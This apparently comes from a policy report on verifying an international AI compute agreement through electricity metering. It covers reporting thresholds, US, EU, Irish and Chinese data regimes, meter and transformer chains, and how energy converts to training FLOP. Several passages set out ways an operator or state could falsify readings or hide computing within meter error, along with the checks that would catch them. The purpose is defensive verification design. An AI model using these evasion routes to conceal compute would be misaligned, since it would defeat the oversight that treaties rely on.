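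A threshold also gives operators a reason to split their computing among smaller sites. Sixty sites with 0.9 MW each would together have 54 MW, and none would have to declare. An American law of December 2026, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), addresses a similar problem in its rules on who pays for the grid. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the September draft, in which those rules apply from 20 MW, counted across sites under common ownership or control. A project built in phases counts from the start if its owner can reasonably expect it to reach 20 MW eventually. Both rules would also work well in a treaty, although a government trying to cheat could hide common ownership more easily than a company could.

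The same draft excludes computing equipment that is "merely ancillary" to a site with another main purpose. This makes sense for sharing out grid costs, since a car factory shouldn't be classified as a data center because it has a server room, but it would be a serious loophole in a treaty. A steelworks that draws 200 MW could house 10 MW of accelerators and still be mainly a steelworks. An AI agreement should apply its threshold to the computing equipment, whatever else is on the site.

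Finally, the drafters have to specify whether megawatts refer to total site demand or IT load. A site with 50 MW of total demand and a PUE of 1.4 has only 36 MW of IT load. A rule written in total demand is therefore looser for efficient sites, which can run more IT load on the same total.

### How often, and to whom

Annual reports would arrive far too late, as would monthly reports from the largest sites. A 1 GW site using the reference accelerator can perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour, close to the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for an entire training run.

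Monthly totals also cannot show whether an operator kept to a cap on power. A site with a 20 MW cap that averaged 17 MW over a month may have drawn 17 MW throughout, or 34 MW for half the month and nothing for the rest. Hourly readings would distinguish these cases. They would also let the verifier match consumption to the operator's log of which jobs ran when, and to the hours when generators were on.

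Hourly readings seem a reasonable default for a declaration. Readings every second would reveal more about the computing work, which would help verifiers but alarm operators. Senator Warren's office asked the EIA to collect similar data from data centers and other large users, in annual reports that include hourly, annual and peak consumption. Hourly figures delivered once a year would still be late, so a treaty would need to specify both how often operators measure consumption and how often they report it.

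In the simplest arrangement, the operator reports its data to its own government, which forwards them to an inspectorate. The weakness is that all the figures pass through the party under inspection. It would be better if the utility also sent its own readings for the same meters directly to the inspectorate, without first seeing the operator's declaration. Where the state owns the utility, this adds little protection against deliberate fraud by the state, but it would still expose a company that was deceiving its own government.

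### Reporting in the United States

The United States has done surprisingly little to measure how much electricity its many data centers use. The usual figure for 2023 is 176 TWh, or 4.4% of national consumption. It is approximate and comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), multiplies shipments of IT equipment by a modelled consumption for each device, then adds a simulated figure for cooling.

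EIA (2025) describes the respondents to the agency's ten electric power surveys as the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity, so a data center that only buys power isn't among them.

In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to try to survey cryptocurrency miners. Two mining companies sued, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive, and it ended soon afterwards (Reuters, *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*). The EIA moved more slowly with data centers, starting three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies that operate data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. A company could decline to answer, and one with twenty data centers could report on only one of them.

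The EIA proposed the national version, Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), which summarises the Federal Register notice, the survey would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, once a year, starting in 2027 with figures for 2026. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents and is taking comments until 26 January 2027. The survey would collect data on energy consumption and on physical and operational characteristics, but the notice doesn't list the questions. In April, TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) had described the agency as moving toward a mandatory survey, but according to Voltgrid News the notice doesn't state whether companies would have to respond.

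A treaty could use the proposed definition of a site almost unchanged. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, the definition covers separate buildings and clearly marked-off areas within buildings, together with their backup power and cooling. It also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Because it includes marked-off areas, it would apply to the accelerators in the steelworks.

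BAAJA creates a second reporting channel, although most of the law is about permits for pipelines, power lines and mines. Section 2114 of the September draft required new reporting on data-center load, and 商傳媒 reports that the bill Congress passed directs the EIA to change its Form 861 to include computing sites. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 (IBTimes UK, *US Energy Bill Promises 'Cheaper, Cleaner Energy', Says Senator*, 2026), and the House followed by 249 to 176 (WBJB, *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*, 2026). The president signed it on 3 December (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*, 2026).

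A separate line for computing on Form 861 may be more useful to a verifier than the new survey. Utilities fill in the form, so the figures would come from the seller of the electricity, and the EIA already publishes the form's data for each utility. If a small utility supplies one very large data center, the published figure for computing would be close to that site's consumption. But the form is annual and doesn't cover power that a site generates for itself.

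Grid regulators are setting up their own reporting channels. 商傳媒 also reports that FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities, including those in PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load registry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, has reportedly submitted standards to FERC for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Such a registry would help a verifier with the first and last lines of the model declaration, but its 50 MW threshold would leave out a site with nearly 30,000 reference accelerators.

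Other bills in Congress use different size thresholds. The *GRID Act* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, defines a data center by a power demand of 20 MW. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), H.R. 9183 would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental impacts every year. The Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. The House has passed another bill, on grid costs, with a threshold of 100 MW. Each threshold suits its bill's purpose, and none was based on how much computing a site could do.

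### The European Union, Ireland and China

The European Union has the closest existing match to the model declaration. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power report each year to a European database. They report the installed IT power, the total energy used and the energy used by the IT equipment, so the PUE can be calculated. They also report water use, waste heat and measures of server and storage capacity. A verifier would also want the number and type of accelerators, which the regulation doesn't ask for, and reports from data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, which it exempts.

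Only about a third of the data centers required to report did so in the first round, according to the European Commission's first assessment. With so many reports missing, it would be hard to find an operator that files false figures. A treaty would have to treat failure to file as a violation in itself, with a deadline measured in weeks.

Ireland uses meter data instead of reports from operators. Its Central Statistics Office calculates how much electricity data centers use from the electricity network's consumption data, and publishes quarterly totals. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. Operators can't distort these totals by failing to report or by misreporting. However, the method depends on knowing which meters belong to data centers, and it misses electricity that they generate on site. It also doesn't show what equipment is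 behind each meter. For total grid consumption alone, it is better than any source the United States or the EU has.

China collects energy data from large users of every kind. Its Energy Conservation Law requires any organisation that uses the equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year to report its energy use annually, and local governments can extend this requirement to organisations that use at least half that much. At the usual conversion rate for electricity, 10,000 tonnes is about 81 GWh, or a steady 9 MW. The Chinese government should therefore already hold yearly figures for most of the companies that matter to an AI agreement. But each organisation reports a total that may cover several sites and many activities besides computing, and foreign inspectors have no right to see the figures.

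### Why statistics cannot stand in for declarations

In the United States, the law largely prevents a treaty from using the data that statistical agencies already gather. According to Voltgrid News, the EIA would collect Form EIA-872 under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and publish the results only as aggregates. Under that act, an agency that collects data under a promise of confidentiality may use it only for statistical purposes, which exclude regulation and law enforcement, unless the respondent consents. An official who knowingly discloses a company's answers can go to prison for up to five years.

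So the EIA could hold exact figures that reveal a violation at a particular site, but its staff would commit a crime by giving those figures to an inspectorate. Outside researchers can apply for access to some confidential EIA data. They have to sign security agreements and may face a background check, according to PRIA's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data*, and the agency expects about 20 applicants a year. This access is for research and would not let anyone accuse a named operator.

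These rules help keep the statistics accurate, because companies answer surveys fairly honestly when the answers can't hurt them. If Congress opened the EIA's files to treaty inspectors, operators with something to hide would start to distort their answers, making the statistics less accurate without improving inspections much. A separate declaration that operators know will be checked avoids this problem.

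The figures agencies publish are too coarse, since even a perfectly measured national total would not reveal an individual training run. The EU's database has the same limitation, because the Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential.

Statistical surveys can still help a verifier indirectly. A few years of results from 1,400 sites would show what PUE is normal in a given climate and how hard operators usually run their equipment. The verifier could then tell whether a declared value was unusual.

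### The operators' case for secrecy

Operators have good reasons to keep consumption figures to themselves. A rival that saw a company's hourly load could estimate how much computing it has, how quickly it is adding more, and perhaps when it started a large training run. Customers who rent data center space may have signed on the condition that nobody learns where their servers are. A list of sites with their substations and backup generators would also help a saboteur. The worry is greater between states, because another state's military planners may read the figures.

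Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of the largest sites from satellite images and permits, so declaring installed capacity would tell rivals little they could not work out themselves. But satellite images do not show hourly consumption, so the operators' argument for keeping it secret is a serious one.

Cost is a weaker objection. The EIA estimates that its annual form takes about 8.7 hours of work per site, or about $830, according to Voltgrid News. Hourly readings would mean more data, but the meters already record them.

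Secrecy also harms people who have no interest in treaties. *Information is Power* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that grid operators without reliable data have to plan for the worst, which raises prices for everyone. It calls on Congress to require standardised reporting to the EIA. In Mississippi, Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* objects that confidentiality makes it impossible to see what large customers contribute to utilities' costs.

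Without measurements, researchers have to estimate how much electricity data centers use, and published estimates of the world total for 2020 differ by a factor of about six. Some researchers add up equipment and assume a consumption for each device, while others extrapolate from an older total or from the growth of internet traffic, and small differences in the assumptions lead to large differences in the results. If national declarations had added up to the lowest estimate, the highest would have implied that about five-sixths of the electricity was missing from them, and a verifier could not have told which estimate was right. Estimates for a single query to a language model also vary widely, and ARI notes that they range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

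An inspectorate can receive hourly readings and publish only whether a site's declaration was consistent. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for stricter confidentiality. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, so that the documents never leave the country. A data center could similarly keep its hourly record in a sealed store on site, where inspectors could read it during a visit and compare it with the monthly totals they already had. Detection would be slower than if the inspectorate received the hourly readings directly.

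## Who reads the meter, and how a false reading is caught

The campus in the model declaration reported drawing 21.6 GWh from the grid in April. Equipment on the two incoming cables measures the electricity, a data link carries the readings to the utility, the utility's billing system adds them up, and the operator enters the total in its declaration. An accidental error or deliberate falsification at any of these steps can make the figure wrong.

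ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, sets detailed rules for the first part of this chain in its *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026). The guide covers only the meters that ERCOT reads itself, so a data center's billing meter may come under different rules, but it shows what a careful grid operator requires.

### From the cable to the declaration

A meter can't handle the current in a 30 MW supply, so *instrument transformers* on the cable reduce the current and voltage by fixed ratios. In Texas they bring the current down to 5 amps at full rating and the voltage typically to 115 or 69 volts. In one of ERCOT's worked examples, the ratios are 120 for current and 60 for voltage, so the true power is 7,200 times what the meter measures. If someone records either ratio wrongly, every reading is wrong by the same factor, and a test of the meter alone won't detect the error.

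These transformers are often on the customer's premises. The metering transformer standard of Western Power (2025), a network company in Western Australia, includes those in customers' own switchboards and substations. A data center operator may therefore have a key to the room, even where the utility is responsible for the equipment. ERCOT's rules make tampering easier to spot by forbidding splices in the wiring between transformer and meter, except at terminal blocks. The utility must also check the wiring at least every three years. A forbidden training run could be over in weeks, so a verifier would also want numbered seals on the terminals and a new test whenever someone breaks a seal.

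The *revenue meter*, which the utility uses to bill its customer, comes next. American accuracy classes come from the American National Standards Institute's standard ANSI C12.20, since merged into ANSI C12.1-2024. A class 0.2 meter, which ERCOT requires, is accurate to within 0.2% at full load. Most other countries follow the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose standard IEC 62053-22 has a similar class, 0.2S.

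The instrument transformers are usually less accurate than the meter. ERCOT's standard class is 0.3% for both current and voltage transformers. If all three devices err in the same direction, the reading is off by 0.8%. If their errors are independent, they combine to the square root of 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3², or about 0.47%. At a 1 GW site, 0.47% is 4.7 MW, enough to run about 2,800 reference accelerators, more than twice as many as the meter's own error could hide.

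Current transformers also have to suit the load. One sized for a hall at full load may measure very small currents poorly, which matters if a treaty requires the operator to keep that hall switched off. The verifier would then need a second set of transformers, rated for lower currents, to tell a few lights from a few racks of servers.

The correction for losses is a less obvious source of error. When the meter is some distance from the point where the customer takes delivery, the utility programs it to add or subtract the energy lost in between. In ERCOT's example, the losses in a transformer and a line come to about 2% of the nominal load, ten times the meter's tolerance. The equipment's owner, who will sometimes be the operator, has to supply the data for this calculation. A verifier should ask for the manufacturer's test report or have an independent company test the transformer.

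ERCOT's meters log every reprogramming, clock change, power loss and switch into test mode, in which the meter stops adding to its totals. ERCOT collects these entries when it reads the meter, and an entry with no matching work order would be a good reason for an inspector to visit. But ERCOT's guide allows four-character passwords, which suggests it was written to guard against dishonest customers more than intelligence services. A state could replace the whole meter, including the log, so inspectors would also have to check the meter's serial number, seal and software.

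The meter must store at least 45 days of 15-minute readings. If someone alters the readings on the data link or in the utility's database, the originals stay in the meter until newer ones overwrite them. An inspector who downloads the memory every six weeks can compare every original reading with the utility's record. When ERCOT can't reach either the main meter or its backup, it estimates the missing readings. A verifier should insist that the utility label these estimates, and should treat frequent ones as a warning.

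The utility also controls the next step, in which its billing system turns the readings into a total. A false total should disagree with the readings still in the meter. The operator controls only the last step, the declaration. If the utility sends the verifier its own copy of the readings, a false declaration is the easiest of these falsehoods to catch.

### Whose meter to trust

The cheapest arrangement is to rely on the utility's records, which already exist and go back to before any treaty. In an ordinary billing dispute, the utility is independent of the operator because it loses money when a meter reads low. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the campus pays about $1.3 million a month, so hiding a tenth of its consumption would cost the utility about $130,000 a month. Under the Texas regulator's *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers*, requests to install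 or remove a meter also go through the utility, so it should know when one changes.

That conflict of interest disappears when the state owns the grid and is itself under suspicion. In China, for example, two state-owned companies supply nearly all of the electricity. A loss of $130,000 a month at one state company would hardly matter to a government that wanted to hide a training run, and the government could order the staff to keep quiet. Private ownership is only a partial safeguard, because a government can also give secret orders to a private utility.

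Having a separate body read the meters does not fully solve this. ERCOT reads its meters itself but, according to the guide, relies on the utilities to approve, verify and certify them. An inspectorate with direct access to the readings would also have to rely on others to check the meters unless it tested the equipment itself.

The operator's own meters are the least independent, but the verifier needs them because the utility's meter usually measures only the supply to the whole site. The figure for IT energy has to come from sub-meters inside. Texas already accepts similar data from owners of large batteries, who may calculate the consumption of their auxiliary equipment and send it to ERCOT's meter if they sign an attestation every year. The attestation makes it easier to punish false reporting but doesn't help detect it.

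The strongest arrangement is for the verifier to install and seal its own meters. Baker and colleagues set out what both sides would need before they could trust such devices. An operator could reasonably fear that a foreign inspectorate's sealed meter contains equipment for espionage or sabotage. The parties could therefore agree to use one design everywhere, as simple as possible and open to inspection. The operator could watch the meters being made, scan them on delivery and take apart a random sample. Keeping the meters off the internet would prevent them from sending data abroad and prevent anyone from sending a harmful command to many of them at once. Inspectors would read the logs on site while the operator's staff watched, as IAEA inspectors do.

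The verifier, conversely, worries that the operator will interfere with the devices once the inspectors have left. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers the verifier trusts, putting the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and regularly inspecting a random sample. An enclosure that prevents tampering altogether would be better but is much harder to build. They acknowledge that securing the devices would be challenging.

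Random sampling works well against widespread tampering. Suppose a site has 200 sub-meters and someone has altered ten. An inspector who opens 40 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If someone has altered only one, the chance falls to 20%. Inspectors should therefore sample the sub-meters but check every meter on an incoming cable at every visit, since there are few of these and each covers a large share of the site. The same odds apply to an operator looking for hidden transmitters.

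Metering the incoming cables is also cheaper than metering each chip. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, whereas precise chip-level readings could require a new part inside the server for each of thousands of chips.

The best compromise is probably a sealed verifier's meter on each incoming cable, next to the utility's meter, with the operator's sub-meters behind them. The verifier's meter should have its own instrument transformers, because an error in shared transformers would affect both meters. Ordinary commercial rules already allow for this. The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017), on private-network metering, provides for a main meter and a check meter, and in some cases lets the check meter have its own set of current transformers.

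### What would contradict a false reading

A false reading has to agree with many other records, and the person who falsifies it rarely controls all of them.

| What is false | Who could arrange it | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio between cable and meter | Operator or utility | A meter at the other end of the line |
| The meter's program or clock | Anyone with its password | The event log and a separate check meter |
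| Readings on the link or in the database | Utility | The meter's memory, read on site |
| The declared total | Operator | The utility's own copy of the readings |
| A supply that the meter does not cover | Operator | The substation total, or an inspection |
| All of the utility's records together | The state | The verifier's meters and inspections |

One way to catch a false reading is to compare the readings at the two ends of the line. Power that leaves a substation must arrive at the data center, apart from losses that an engineer can calculate. The line in ERCOT's example is 7.36 miles long and loses about 267 kW, or roughly 1%, when it carries 26 MW. If the meter at the substation reads 26.3 MW, the meter at the data center should read about 26 MW, and a reading of 24 MW there would leave 2 MW unexplained.

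The way the gap changes with the load helps identify its cause. Losses in a line rise with the square of the current, so they quadruple when the load doubles. A gap caused by a meter that always reads 5% low would only double, and one caused by equipment drawing steady power from the line wouldn't change. A month of hourly readings should be enough to tell these patterns apart if the site's load varies, but many AI data centers run at a nearly constant load, which makes the test much less useful.

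The verifier can use the substation total to extend the same check to the campus's neighbours. All the power that enters the substation must leave through its outgoing lines, apart from small losses. If 90 MW enters, the campus reports 30 MW and the other customers together report 52 MW, about 8 MW is missing. To hide the gap, someone would have to add it to other customers' readings, and those customers would object to their bills. If the campus is the only customer, no one else would be billed for the missing power, so the verifier should compare readings one substation further up the grid.

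The next check is against the customer's electricity bills. Dividing the energy charge by the tariff gives the energy the customer paid for, and bank records and tax filings should show the same payment. Bills are most useful for catching readings that were changed later. If a utility edits last year's readings, they will no longer match the bills it sent at the time, and the customer and its auditors may still have copies. Bills cannot expose a reading that was already false when the utility sent the bill.

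The network operator's control room also measures the flows on major lines continuously, to avoid overloading them rather than for billing. ERCOT's guide lists control-room data among the sources it can use to estimate a missing reading. These measurements are usually less accurate than a revenue meter's, but they are hard to falsify for long. Engineers need true figures to run the grid safely, so a state would have to keep a second set for inspectors, false in some places and matching the real figures everywhere else. Where lines cross a border, the neighbouring country has its own readings.

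All these comparisons can miss electricity that never passes through a recorded line. Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They suggest comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output. An inspector can also clamp a portable instrument around a cable and compare its reading with the installed meter's at that moment. Hour counters and fuel records can show whether a generator has been running.

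Inspectors can't trace every cable on every visit, so they should choose a few halls at random and announce them as late as possible. In each hall, they could compare the wiring with a drawing of the site's electrical connections. Elexon's *Code of Practice 2*, part of the British market rules, requires such a drawing for metering equipment and includes rules on sealing. Britain also has third parties inspect metering systems, and Elexon's *TAA Working Instructions* (2015) describe how the company responsible then submits a plan to correct any faults. Most of the discrepancies that inspectors find under a treaty will probably be wrong ratios or bad wiring, and the treaty would not last long if it treated each one as cheating. It could use the British correction procedure for these ordinary mistakes.

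### The Chinese growth figures

Wasil and colleagues cite the suspicion that China overstated its growth as a precedent for energy monitoring. Their source is Owyang and Shell's *China's Economic Data* (2017), a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The review's findings are more mixed than Wasil and colleagues suggest.

The best-known test in the review is by the economist Thomas Rawski, who used total energy rather than electricity. According to official figures, China's economy grew by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while its energy consumption fell by 12.8%. Energy use per unit of output would have had to fall by 30% in three years, which seemed unlikely for an industrialising country. Rawski compared this with periods of fast growth in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China itself a decade earlier, and in each one output and energy use both rose by double-digit percentages. He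 concluded that the Chinese economy had probably grown by only 0.4% to 11.4% over the five years from 1997 to 2001.

The energy figures caused at least part of that puzzle. China later revised them upward for those years, largely because small coal mines had not reported all their output. Even the original figures showed electricity output rising by about a fifth between 1997 and 2000, so a test based on electricity alone would have raised much less suspicion.

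The review discusses electricity as part of the Li index. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, said in 2007 that he preferred electricity production, rail cargo and bank loans to the official growth figures. The economists Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel fitted an index of these series to official growth from 2000 to 2009 and used it to predict growth up to 2012. The predictions matched the official figures, including a slowdown. Satellite measurements of night-time light, however, implied growth of 57% between 1992 and 2006, compared with an official figure of about 122%. Owyang and Shell conclude that the size of the economy may well be overstated but that recent growth rates are more reliable, and that accusations of deliberate falsification are "likely misplaced".

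One objection to the method is that energy use can fall for honest reasons, such as better efficiency or a shift from factories to services. Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice* makes this point about a quarter in which manufacturing shrank while retail sales held up. A verifier has the same difficulty because the computing done per kilowatt-hour also changes.

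Another objection is that the government compiles the energy figures too. Scissors doubted both the power data and the growth data in *China Gets Greener?* (2008), and Radio Free Asia's *China's Energy Claims Add to GDP Doubts* notes that the statistics bureau uses its own formulas to convert all energy to coal equivalent. Resource Insights (2015), however, quotes an energy specialist who says the electricity figures are quite reliable and later revisions have been minor. Breaking Energy's *Coal Shortage Causes Short Supply Of Power in China* (2014) warns against relying on any single Chinese data set.

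The precedent's main weakness for an AI treaty is that the motive for cheating would be different. Owyang and Shell explain that local officials inflated growth because their superiors judged them by it. *Are Chinese Economic Statistics Reliable?* (Lau 2018) reports that several local governments, including Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, have since admitted to overstating their figures. Those officials had much less reason to falsify electricity readings, which is partly why economists found the readings useful. Under a treaty that limits computing by metering electricity, a cheating state would want to falsify the readings themselves.

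The case is a good example of checking a total against its parts. The national statistics bureau knew that provinces exaggerated their figures, so it corrected for this and in 2015 reported an economy about 7% smaller than the provincial sum. A substation total provides a similar check, except that the state might supply the total.

Owyang and Shell also point out that growth indexes would not reveal that an economy's size had been overstated for many years. Similarly, a meter that has read 10% low since installation will show nothing odd in its trend. The verifier has to test the incoming meters and their transformers against an instrument it trusts before it accepts the first declaration.

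## Turning metered energy into an estimate of computing

A trusted meter gives the verifier a number of megawatt-hours, but an agreement may well set its limit in FLOP. Converting one into the other takes five more numbers, all of which vary between sites. If the operator cooperates and reports honestly, the conversion has three steps:

AI energy = energy at the site meter ÷ PUE × AI share of the IT load

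accelerator-hours = AI energy ÷ IT power per accelerator

FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

The 3,600 turns hours into seconds, because the peak rate is in FLOP per second.

Suppose a site draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days and contains only reference accelerators. The meter records 216 GWh. Dividing by a PUE of 1.2 leaves 180 GWh for the IT equipment, all of it for AI. Each accelerator needs 1.389 kW, including its share of the other IT equipment, so 180 GWh is about 130 million accelerator-hours, or 60,000 chips running for the whole 90 days. At 989 teraFLOP/s and 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

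### Where the five factors come from

If the verifier trusts the sub-meters on the IT load, it can start from the IT energy and ignore the PUE. Otherwise it has to assume a PUE, which varies a lot between sites. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report an average of 1.52, but many of the surveyed sites are old. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives larger sites more weight and reports 1.36. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI assumes 1.4 for data centers outside the biggest cloud companies, so 1.09 to 1.4 seems a fair range for a large AI site.

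The AI share is the fraction of the IT load that goes to accelerators and their supporting equipment. The operator of a dedicated AI campus might honestly declare anything from 90 to 100%, though checking that figure is a separate problem.

Published estimates of IT power per accelerator are often wrong. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) notes that many of them multiply the manufacturer's maximum power by the training time, and that manufacturers specify the power of chips much better than that of whole servers or clusters. The H100 server rated at 10.2 kW drew 8.4 kW, which works out to about 1.16 kW per accelerator once storage and network switches are included. Epoch AI instead adds 14% to the rated server power for other IT equipment, which gives 1.45 kW per accelerator. A verifier could measure the actual figure at a cooperative site by running a known job for a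 day and reading the sub-meter.

The peak rate comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. Baker and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could collude with an operator from the same country. They suggest checking the chip by comparing it with a known one, or by removing its layers one by one and scanning them. A more common difficulty is that a chip's peak rate depends on the number format. An H100 reaches 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers.

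Utilisation is the hardest factor to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software, and that about 50% is already common in training. A range of 30 to 50% covers both poorly tuned and very good training runs. It doesn't cover sites that answer users' requests, where utilisation can be far lower.

Failures reduce the useful work further. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a "goodput" of 93% for Gemini 2.5, meaning that Google lost about 7% of the training progress it would otherwise have made. Energy use also depends on the operator's settings. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* describes a test in which the same image classifier took four times as much energy to train when the server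 processed 512 images at a time as when it processed 4,096.

### How far the answer can move

The table changes one factor at a time in the 100 MW example and leaves the others at their reference values.

| Factor | Reference value | Plausible range | Resulting FLOP (× 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.09 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| AI share of the IT load | 100% | 90 to 100% | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| IT power per accelerator | 1.39 kW | 1.45 to 1.16 kW | 1.8 to 2.2 |
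| Utilisation | 40% | 30 to 50% | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Peak rate | 989 teraFLOP/s | 989 to 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 1.8 to 3.7 |
| All five together | | | 1.0 to 6.1 |

The site did between 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with every factor at its least favourable value, and 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with every factor at its most favourable. If the verifier knows that the site used a 16-bit number format, the upper end halves to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

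The factors are unlikely to all err in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they combine roughly as those of a meter and its transformers do, and the likely range for 16-bit work is about 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^26. That is an uncertainty of around a third either way, compared with about half a percent for the metering. A deceptive operator can widen the range, and Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power alone constrains covert computing "only weakly".

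Baker and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse. The verifier starts from the FLOP that the operator declares and works out how many accelerator-hours that work should have needed with efficient software. Suppose the operator of the 100 MW site declares a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, that takes 84 million accelerator-hours. The metered energy corresponds to 130 million, so the declared run leaves about a third of the hours unaccounted for. An honest operator whose software achieved only 32.5% utilisation would show the same gap.

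Assuming a lower utilisation would clear the honest operator of suspicion, but it would let a dishonest one hide some of its computing. Baker and colleagues propose assuming the best utilisation that operators can achieve in practice, and helping less skilled operators reach it. They acknowledge that this help amounts to technology transfer between rivals. It would be politically difficult, although the gains are limited because no software can exceed 100% of a chip's peak rate.

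As calculated earlier, a 0.2% metering error at a 1 GW site can hide 2 MW, enough power for about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore train a model above that threshold in about eight months using only the power that falls within one good meter's margin of error.

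### What the same energy buys on newer chips

All of these figures assume H100s. A verifier that doesn't know which chips are in the building faces a much wider range of possible computing totals, because each generation of chips does more computing per joule than the last.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each chip's rated power by its dense 16-bit rate. By this measure, a trillion operations take 1.28 joules on NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, about 0.71 on the H100, and 0.44 on the B200, from the Blackwell generation of 2024. For Rubin, Blackwell's successor, NVIDIA gives figures for a whole site, in which 100 MW supports 40,000 chips with a combined 16-bit peak of 160 million teraFLOP/s.

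The table compares all four on the same basis, assuming that power at the site meter is about 2.4 times chip power for the A100 and B200, as it is for the reference accelerator, and that every chip runs at 40% utilisation.

| Accelerator | Peak at the site meter, 16-bit (trillion FLOP per joule) | FLOP from 216 GWh, 16-bit (× 10^26) | FLOP from 216 GWh, 8-bit (× 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.33 | 1.0 | no 8-bit floating point |
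| H100 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| B200 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Rubin | 1.6 | 5.0 | 22 |

The same 216 GWh can power about 21 times as much computing on Rubin with 8-bit numbers as on the A100 with 16-bit numbers. The 2 MW hidden by the metering error could power 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year on Rubin with 8-bit numbers, more than the 10^26 threshold in the revoked American order.

The Rubin line is probably too high. NVIDIA's figures assume its own site design, and the company doesn't specify whether the 100 MW includes cooling. If the figure excludes cooling, the results should be about a sixth lower. Keeping such a fast chip at 40% utilisation may also be difficult, because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In Google's accelerators, called TPUs, the 16-bit peak rate per chip rose about 50-fold between the TPU v2 of 2017 and the Ironwood chip of 2025, while memory bandwidth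 rose only about tenfold, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for measuring a chip's efficiency on real work, because moving data takes most of the energy and peak operations per watt don't predict how much energy the chip will use when serving a model. A verifier should therefore test each new type of chip before relying on its datasheet.

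### Which operations count

The number format matters more with each generation of accelerators. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak rate on the H100, but on Rubin it raises the rate more than fourfold, from 4,000 to 17,500 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA also lists 35,000 teraFLOP/s for training on Rubin in its own 4-bit format. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs already use 8-bit numbers, so the 16-bit figure for the reference accelerator could be half the true rate even on an H100.

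An agreement has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. American export controls multiply a chip's operation rate by the number of bits, so an H100 gets the same score in either format. On Rubin, that method reduces the difference between the highest and lowest scores from a factor of almost nine to a factor of about two. Weighting by bits makes chips easier to compare, but it seems wrong for a limit on training runs. If the operator manages rounding errors well, a model trained with 8-bit operations is about as capable as one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Weighting by bits would therefore let an operator who switched to 8-bit use twice as many operations under the same limit. It would be better to count every operation equally and require operators to declare the format.

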